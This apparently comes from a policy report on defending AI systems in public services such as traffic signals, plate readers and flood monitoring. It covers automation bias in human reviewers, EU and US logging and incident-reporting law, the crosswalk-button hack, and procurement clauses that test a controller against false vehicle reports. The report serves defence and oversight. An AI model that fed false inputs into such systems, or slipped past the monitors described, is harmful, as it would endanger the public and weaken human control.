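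Being able to intervene helps only if the overseer notices that something is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong, which resembles manipulation. The least experienced group rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45%. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the scan, which is more evidence than an officer with a blurred photograph usually has.

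People also miss problems when an automated system fails to flag them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students doing a simulated flight task responded correctly to 97% of certain events without an automated aid, but to 59% when they had an aid that failed to flag those events. A manipulator who hides a real flood or a stolen car from a monitoring system relies on the same effect. The size of the drop may differ for trained dispatchers, since the participants were students using a simulator.

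Field evidence from policing is thinner but consistent with this. In their independent report on the Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition, Fussey and Murray (2019) counted 42 matches that staff had to judge. Staff rejected 16 and treated 26 as credible. Officers then stopped 22 people, 14 of whom had been misidentified. Human review removed many of the errors, but most of the stops were still mistaken, even though nobody was trying to deceive the system. Staff had little time to decide because the person on the screen was walking away.

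A signal controller that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, too many for an operator to approve each one. The operator needs a summary in which an attack would stand out, and the Cologne results suggest including each road's share of green time and how often the lights change. With honest reports, the attacker's road got 46% of the green time and the lights changed at 82% of decisions. With up to twenty false cars per lane, that road got 72% and the lights changed at only 42%. Both figures come from the lights themselves, so false reports cannot hide them. A display of reported queues would mislead the operator, since it would show a busy road getting the green it seemed to need.

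Operators in the other services also need evidence that the AI did not produce or filter. An officer needs the original photograph, the source of the listing and when somebody last confirmed it. A flood forecaster needs each gauge's raw reading beside those of neighbouring gauges. Both should see how often similar alerts have been real. A reviewer's decision must also reach whoever can halt the response, which did not happen at the school in Baltimore County.

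Agencies can measure how well their own reviewers perform. Airports test baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener that the weapon was not real. A police force could test its reviewers the same way by sending them false alerts, provided that none of the alerts could reach a patrol.

### What the law requires and what is only advice

| Document | Status | Whom it binds | What it requires or advises |
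|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Law, from December 2027 for new systems on the high-risk list | Providers and deployers | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; suspension of a risky system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Law, formally applicable since August 2026 | Providers | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| NIS2 Directive | Law, through each country's own statute | Road authorities and other essential services | Continuity plans; a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours |
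| Memorandum M-26-14 | Binding inside the US federal government | Federal agencies | Security logs, searchable for six months and retrievable for a year |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Advice | Nobody | Set points at which to return to non-AI control |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and trace how the system operated. For remote face recognition, the log must include the time of use, the database searched, the image that produced a match and the people who verified it. Logs kept for only the six-month minimum may not reach back to the start of a slow attack, such as one that gradually shifts an air monitor's readings.

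Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an agency to suspend a high-risk system, and to notify the provider and the market surveillance authority, if the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not specify what should replace the system. Article 15 lists backup and fail-safe plans only as optional measures for providers, so a city could lawfully suspend its traffic controller and fall back on signal timings that leave drivers waiting longer.

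Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after it or the agency becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A traffic jam that clears the same day is unlikely to count as irreversible, so the two-day limit would rarely apply to manipulated signals. The deadlines also run only from when someone notices the incident, and the tampering in Xi'an went on for about a month.

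The provider must investigate without delay and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An agency that wants its signals working again quickly should therefore have a copy of the model, settings and logs ready, so that repairs do not destroy the evidence.

It is doubtful whether anyone has to report yet. When the European Union postponed the main high-risk rules, Article 73 kept its August 2026 start, as did the duty to register systems. A provider could again argue that it has nothing to report on until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave companies a draft to prepare from. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final guidance was due in August 2025 but had not come out by the timeline's last update.

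In the European Union, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose AI model now generally reports to the Commission's AI Office. Road traffic systems are an exception, and reports about them still go to national authorities. A vendor whose call-triage tool and signal controller are both hit by a single attack could therefore have to report to two different regulators.

**NIS2**, the EU's 2022 directive on network and information security, covers road authorities that control traffic and operators of intelligent transport systems, usually if they are medium-sized or larger. It does not cover police forces. The exclusion that may leave some town halls outside the AI Act's road traffic rules also applies here. Countries had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many were late.

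NIS2 requires more than the AI Act for the fallback itself, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. Covered bodies must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month after that. NIS2's definition of an incident includes anything that compromises the "authenticity" of data, which fits a false vehicle report better than the AI Act's list of attacks does. A road authority could therefore have to report a manipulation under NIS2 that its AI vendor never has to report.

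**Federal logging in the United States.** *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB M-26-14), requires federal agencies to monitor events in real time and keep enough records to investigate a break-in afterwards. It replaced a 2021 rule that had made agencies keep large amounts of data with little clear use. The new rule covers sensors, industrial controllers and systems that contractors run for an agency, so it should apply to a federal river gauge, but it does not apply to a city's traffic lights.

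The memorandum's log retention periods do not quite match. One appendix requires logs to be searchable for at least six months, but the scale for judging progress requires only three months at level 3, the highest level with an initial deadline. Agencies must reach that level within 320 days after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes technical guidance, which was due on 20 August 2026. If CISA met that date, the deadline falls in early July 2027.

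The required logs would help with device takeover and altered records, because they must show who acted, what was modified or destroyed, and which devices joined or left the network. At level 3 an agency must also regularly hash its logs, computing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them. But the memorandum does not list an AI system's inputs or decisions among the required records, so a false queue report could appear in the logs as an ordinary message.

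CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes closer to addressing manipulated inputs. Agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK contributed to it. Operational technology is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, and the guidance gives automated traffic flow as an example. It advises operators to log the inputs, outputs and times of AI decisions under an identity separate from any person's, and to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system. It also advises that staff practise checking AI outputs against other sensors and keep their manual skills. The guidance says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

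CISA also tells operators to plan how they would bypass or replace the AI, and to compare its false alarms with how often real events occur. The same comparison determines whether switching is worthwhile at the Cologne junction. All of this is voluntary. A city can adopt it as policy or write it into a contract, but no regulator will check whether the city follows it.

Two pieces of CISA's advice need care where someone may be manipulating the data. CISA recommends updating models continuously with new operational data, which would teach a model the attacker's false readings unless staff remove them first. It also suggests that operators can move from fixed safety limits to anomaly detection software as they gain experience. A slow drift in the data can corrupt that software's baseline, as in the air station example, so a fixed limit should stay in place as a backup.

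## Procurement terms and standards

A city can make CISA's voluntary advice binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract. Most agencies buy or lease their signal controllers, plate readers and forecasting software, so they can demand a test report, a patch deadline or a copy of the logs without waiting for a statute. Their bargaining power depends on the vendor wanting the sale, and it drops once they have signed.

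Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures. A good contract clause is one such tool. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, which is hard for an engineer to check until someone specifies the attack and the acceptable loss. A contract can specify both. But it binds only the parties that sign it, so it doesn't restrain a thief who tapes over his license plate or an official who blocks his own city's air sampler.

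### The talking crosswalks

On the weekend of 12 April 2025, crosswalk buttons at about 20 junctions in Silicon Valley played AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Twelve of the junctions were in downtown Palo Alto and four were in Redwood City, according to KTVU's *Hacked crosswalk buttons play spoofed voices of tech billionaires*. The rest were in Menlo Park, where the state's transport department, Caltrans, runs the buttons on the main road.

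Technicians can load new audio onto newer crosswalk buttons from a nearby phone, using the manufacturer's app and a password. WIRED's April 2026 investigation, *The Dumbest Hack of the Year Exposed a Very Real Problem*, found that the default passwords were published and that no record showed who had uploaded the audio. Hernandez reports in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*, based on emails released under California's public records law, that Caltrans had never changed the manufacturer's default passwords.

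That finding covers only some of the buttons. SFist's *Now We Know How Hackers Reprogrammed Peninsula Crosswalks* (2025) blames Caltrans for the whole episode, but The Almanac reports that, of the affected buttons, Caltrans operated only those in Menlo Park. Redwood City would not say how the intruders got in. The manufacturer, Polara, said they had used "valid credentials", which could include a default password, so the same explanation is likely for both cities.

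Redwood City had employed no signal technicians for several years and relied on a contractor, CalWest. Two days after the prank, the city manager, Melissa Stevenson-Diaz, asked whether city staff or the contractor should have changed the password at installation, according to emails obtained by The Daily Dot. According to WIRED, the contract called for "reasonable diligence and best judgment" and did not mention passwords.

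The cities and Caltrans switched off the audio while they made repairs, which removed a safety feature for blind pedestrians, who use it to tell when they can cross. Jessie Lorenz, who is blind and took part in San Francisco's negotiations over these signals, considers the seemingly harmless hack dangerous and a civil rights violation, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold (2025), a disability-rights practice.

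The Palo Alto case was a device takeover, not an attack on an AI decision. The city said its signals were otherwise working normally, and AI was used only to make the voices. The case is therefore not evidence of how easily someone could fool an AI signal controller. It does show how a city can fail to assign a basic security task to anyone, and then have no log to help it find the intruder. A city that bought an AI controller on the same terms would have the same two problems.

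Polara pulled its app within 48 hours and later reissued it with stricter password rules, a limit on wrong attempts and an option to turn off wireless access. But the security company Bitdefender (2026) cites local reports that somebody changed the messages on newly installed crosswalk units in Denver in 2026, again by using factory passwords.

### A clause that already existed

Fifteen months before the Silicon Valley prank, the US Federal Highway Administration published wording that addressed this mistake. *Cybersecurity Language for the Procurement of Intelligent Transportation System Equipment* (Lukasik, Oden and colleagues, 2024) contains sample clauses that agencies can paste into a tender, including one that forbids contractors to deliver devices with default manufacturer passwords. In July 2024, the agency directed road departments to the document in its *Transportation Cybersecurity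 Resources* (2024).

The sample clauses are not binding, and agencies had made little use of such terms. Lukasik and colleagues questioned seven state and local agencies, including Caltrans headquarters. All but one had some cybersecurity language in their general purchasing documents, but very few of their device specifications contained any. Only a quarter of the vendors they approached replied. The answers in the document appear to come from a camera maker. According to them, the company had no written guidance on configuring its devices securely and no programme for handling reports of flaws.

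The samples also have gaps that matter for AI. They cover roadside devices but not servers and traffic management software, where a model would usually run. They include all seven types of clause for cameras, plate readers and signal controllers, but only four for road weather stations and vehicle detectors. An AI system relies on readings from these sensors, so a buyer worried about false data should ask their makers for at least all seven types.

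### What American buyers must do

The White House (2025) released two budget office memoranda for federal agencies, M-25-22 on buying AI and another on high-impact AI, and presented both as ways to speed up adoption. M-25-22 has applied to new solicitations since the autumn of 2025. It directs agencies to include contract terms on testing and monitoring after the sale, on notice before a vendor adds new AI features, and on taking their data and models to another supplier. It also bars vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without consent. An agency that follows M-25-22 will have several of the terms it needs against manipulation, although the memorandum mainly addresses cost, competition and control of data.

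M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is narrower. It implements an executive order against ideological bias and covers large language models that federal agencies procure. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, and the exclusions include models that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

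The two principles in M-26-04, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, concern how the vendor built the model, not manipulation by outsiders, such as planting text in a pollution complaint to change a model's summary. The documentation that vendors must supply could still help a buyer investigate such manipulation. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a standard AI clause for the shared contracts it runs, which would bind vendors only once included in a signed contract.

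None of this binds cities. A much older rule does, at least when they spend federal highway money. Under 23 CFR Part 940, in force since 2001, every "intelligent transportation" project paid for from the Highway Trust Fund must have a systems engineering analysis, on a scale that suits the project. The analysis must set out, among other things:

- the roles and responsibilities of the agencies taking part
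- the requirements for the system
- the alternative technologies the agency considered
- the applicable standards and testing procedures
- the procedures and resources for running the system afterwards.

The agency must demonstrate compliance before the federal government authorises construction funding. None of the items required in the analysis is about attackers, but an engineer who completes it properly has to state who maintains a device and how it will be tested, and could add who sets the passwords and what false inputs the system must withstand. A state transport department could ask for those two additions in every analysis without any change to the federal rule. However, an agency can also treat the analysis as just a form to complete.

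American cities also rely on each other for procurement terms. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and it now includes hundreds of public agencies. The coalition publishes free templates, including a fact sheet on which a vendor describes its system's training data and performance, and a vendor agreement that a city can attach to a contract. The templates bind nobody until a vendor signs. Their main value is probably that a small city can point to a text that many other buyers also use.

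### Model clauses and product law in Europe

The EU's model clauses for buying AI are voluntary. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The full version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, logging, human oversight and resistance to attack, and a light version covers other systems. Neither payment nor liability is covered, so a buyer who uses the clauses still has to write the terms that hold a vendor to its commitments.

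They may be most useful where the Act does not apply, or does not apply yet. A smaller city whose signals fall outside the high-risk category can still sign the full version, as can an authority whose existing system has until August 2030 to comply. The vendor is then bound by contract, from the day of signature, to obligations it would otherwise have years later or never.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers, importers and distributors of products with digital elements, such as cameras and roadside controllers. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell products in a secure default configuration, protect them against unauthorised access and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A crosswalk button shipped with a published default password would probably violate these requirements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that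 attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it, and to inform affected users. American cities have to negotiate for the same notice in their contracts.

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties do not apply to products sold before December 2027 unless they are substantially modified later. Roadside equipment often lasts more than five years, so buyers this year still need a contract clause on updates. The Act also requires member states to ensure that public buyers take its security requirements into account, which gives procurement officers a legal reason to reject a cheaper but less secure product.

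The British government's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* advise public bodies to avoid dependence on one supplier and to plan for testing throughout a system's life. The Procurement Act 2023 binds most public buyers in England, including councils and police forces. These buyers must normally set at least three performance indicators for contracts worth more than £5 million and publish the results. A council could use the result of an attack test as one of these indicators. British law has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024, but public equipment such as crosswalk buttons may lack this protection.

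### Nine clauses and the failures behind them

The table lists terms that a buyer of a signal system, plate reader or monitoring network could ask for.

| Clause | What it requires | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | The vendor lists the attackers and false inputs that the system must withstand | The I-SIG signal software planned around one car's false report, in simulation |
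| Right to test | The agency or its chosen tester may attack the system and read the full results | Flock released a summary of Bishop Fox's tests, without the findings |
| Data-source integrity | A record of each sensor, who can open it and which other source checks it | An official in Xi'an got the key and password to an air station he had no right to enter |
| Strong login | No factory or shared passwords, and a second proof of identity for remote access | The crosswalk buttons, and stolen passwords for Flock accounts |
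| Patch deadlines | Dates for issuing and for installing each fix, by severity | Flock saw no immediate need to fix devices in the field in May 2025 |
| Notice of model changes | Warning and a new test before a new model, threshold or data source goes live | No public case found here; the risk is that the system in use is not the one tested |
| Logs owned by the agency | A copy that the vendor and its contractors cannot edit | Nobody could tell who had uploaded the crosswalk audio |
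| Incident notice | A deadline in hours, running from discovery | Flock said in June 2026 that its cloud had not been hacked, and its lawyers alleged unlawful access in September |
| Fallback on exit | Working backups, returned data and removal of equipment by a set date | Evanston, Illinois, ended its Flock contract and then found the cameras back up |

A patch deadline has to bind both the company that writes the fix and whoever installs it. CISA warned that older versions of a signal controller program made by Econolite let anyone on the network read certain files without a password, including one containing usernames and weakly protected passwords. The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that manufacturers agree to patch flaws of that severity within 60 days, but a city stays exposed until it installs the patch.

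They suggest that vendors give notice within 72 hours of learning of a flaw and within 24 hours of a fix becoming available. They also advise shorter deadlines for breaches that could affect safe operation. For example, an agency running a triage tool for emergency calls might reasonably want same-day notice.

City of Pleasanton's *Scope of Work* (2025), a tender for traffic signal maintenance in California, forbids the contractor to change signal timing except under the direction of the city's traffic engineers. The same clause works for a model update or a lower alert threshold in an AI contract, because it names the restricted act and the people who can authorise it.

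### Two clauses with numbers

"Reasonable diligence" can't fail a test, so a dispute over it ends in an argument between lawyers. A measurable clause has a result that both sides can see. For logins, a city could write:

> The contractor will not hand over any device that accepts a factory password. Each device will have its own password of at least 12 characters. The agency will try the factory password on 20 devices of its choice. If any device accepts it, the contractor will recheck every device at its own expense, and the agency will withhold 10% of the price until no device in a new sample of 20 accepts it.

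The password length follows ISO/TC 204's *Device and Application Security Policy Recommendations*, which draws on a Federal Highway Administration programme. Lukasik and colleagues suggest only eight characters. Either requirement would have ruled out the crosswalk buttons Polara sold at the time, because their app used a four-digit code. This is a reason to put the clause in the purchase contract, since a maintenance contractor cannot set a longer password than the product accepts.

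The sample of 20 is likely to detect widespread neglect. If one device in ten still has its factory password, the chance of finding at least one such device is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$. If one in twenty does, the chance falls to 64%. A city with 40 or 50 devices should check them all.

For a signal controller that accepts radio reports, the threat model and the right to test can share a clause:

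> A tester chosen by the agency will simulate this junction with its measured traffic and with traffic a fifth lighter and a fifth heavier. The tester will know how the controller and its input checks work. When up to ten false vehicles per lane are reported on any one approach, the mean wait must not exceed the longer of 1.5 times the mean wait without false reports and that wait plus three seconds. The vendor will pay for a new test after any change to the model, its settings or its data sources.

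Under this clause, the limit for the simulated Cologne junction would be about 8.3 seconds. Its controller would fail because the false reports raised the wait to 15.4 seconds. The five retrained controllers would also fail on average, with a wait of 11.9 seconds under attack. The three-second allowance is for quiet hours, when a 50% increase in delay may add only a second, too little for drivers to notice.

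No one has yet shown that a learned controller on sale today would pass the test, so a buyer may have to accept a looser limit or require the vendor to check reports against the loop detectors in the road. A limit on the mean wait still allows a long wait on one side road, so a city with a fire station there should add a maximum for that approach. The buyer and vendor can negotiate these numbers, and once the vendor has agreed to them, the buyer has much less need to rely on its sales claims.

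### Small cities and reluctant vendors

A town of 30,000 people may be unable to do any of this, because it has no security engineer and a national vendor can afford to lose its order. Redwood City had no signal technicians.

Joint purchasing addresses part of that problem. C/CAG's *Smart Corridor Field Device Maintenance and Repair Services* (2022) is a draft agreement under which San Mateo County and its 20 cities and towns, acting as one body, would hire Econolite to maintain shared traffic equipment. Redwood City and Menlo Park, where the crosswalk prank happened, are both in that county, so they already had a way to bargain jointly, though the draft covered different devices. Joint purchasing also spreads the cost of testing. If an attack test of one controller model cost $60,000, each of 20 cities would pay $3,000, about what Miovision says it costs to retime a single junction.

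A shared contract also spreads its mistakes. If the common text omits password requirements, 20 cities' contracts omit them. If the 20 cities use the same product, one flaw makes all of them vulnerable, which is a reason to insist on the patch clause before any other term.

Vendors may also refuse to be tested, sometimes for fair reasons. An attack on a live cloud service could disturb other customers, and a full report could expose the system's weaknesses if it leaked. Testing a separate copy of the system at agreed hours, under a confidentiality term, addresses most of these concerns. Lukasik and colleagues expect many vendors to lack the necessary processes today, and suggest giving them up to a year to comply and holding back perhaps 10% of the payment until they do. They warn that without such a transition some vendors could not bid.

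There is modest evidence that testing is worth arguing with vendors over. U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Cybersecurity (2025 Update)* (2025) reports that penetration tests and red-team exercises have let agencies find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Shared test bodies can also change what vendors will accept. In face recognition, 45 developers submitted software to NIST's 2023 tests of disguises and other presentation attacks, and no single city had to persuade them. Signal controllers and plate readers do not seem to have a comparable public test, and building one would probably help small buyers more than any template.

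If a vendor with no real competitor still refuses, the agency can at least strike out any licence term that forbids testing or publishing results, as some software contracts do. Its technicians can then run their own simple tests without breaching the agreement.

### Unenforced clauses and empty certificates

Boston's trial is the best available evidence that contract terms go unenforced. Outside agencies could see the city's plate data even though the contract required Flock to keep it separate. The trial also suggests a partial remedy. The police found the error themselves after the company had told them that sharing was off, so an agency should prefer clauses whose breach its own staff can detect.

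Money matters too. Suppose a vendor saves an amount $s$ by skipping a duty, the agency withholds $r$ until the duty is done, and the agency's check catches a breach with probability $q$. A vendor that cares only about money will comply if

$$q\,r > s.$$

If the agency withholds 10% of a $200,000 contract, the vendor has $20,000 at stake. If the sample check finds neglect 88% of the time, a vendor that doesn't change the passwords would lose $17,600 on average, surely more than changing them would cost. If nobody checks, the vendor loses nothing, whatever the size of the penalty. In practice a failed check only delays the payment until the vendor does the work, so the agency should add a fixed charge for each failure.

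Agencies may also collect certificates without thinking about what they certify. For example, one clause in Lukasik and colleagues' sample text requires the manufacturer to certify that its software has a "rating of medium or higher" on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where a higher rating means a more severe flaw. Read literally, this means the software must have at least a moderately serious flaw. The drafters presumably meant the opposite, but a city that copied the text into a tender would be asking manufacturers for a certificate they could not sensibly sign.

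Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of most ordinary products also assess themselves, and their declarations concern the security of the device. A camera can meet every requirement and still misread an altered plate. A certificate therefore justifies skipping only the checks it covers. For a plate reader, the agency might not need to test the update mechanism but would still need to test whether tape on a plate causes a misread. Buyers need someone who can tell which checks a certificate covers, which is the strongest argument for cities to share one competent engineer before they share anything else.

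### Leaving a vendor

A city's threat to cancel gives the other contract clauses much of their force, and American cities have used it most with license plate readers. Concerns about privacy and federal access to the data drove many of the recent cancellations more than fear of false readings did, and Denver kept the technology and only changed its supplier. The vendor Flock has since tightened its rules on logins and misuse, but senators were pressing the company at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the cancellations contributed.

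Ending a vendor contract can lead to disputes. Evanston told Flock in August 2025 that it was ending their contract. The company took down most of the cameras, then reinstalled them without the city's permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras. Flock disputed the city's right to terminate. A clause setting a removal date and cutting off the vendor's access to data on the day of notice would have left less to dispute.

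A city can switch off a plate reader and lose only an investigative tool, but its traffic lights have to keep running, so an exit clause for signals has to preserve a working system. Lukasik and colleagues' samples include requests for a backup of every controller's configuration and a recovery image of each device, from which a technician can restore it without reinstalling the software. They also include licences that let the agency repair, replace and expand the system without depending on the original vendor. For an AI controller, the agency should add a tested non-AI timing plan and its own copy of the detector data. It should also run the junction on that plan for a day each year while the vendor is still available to help with problems.
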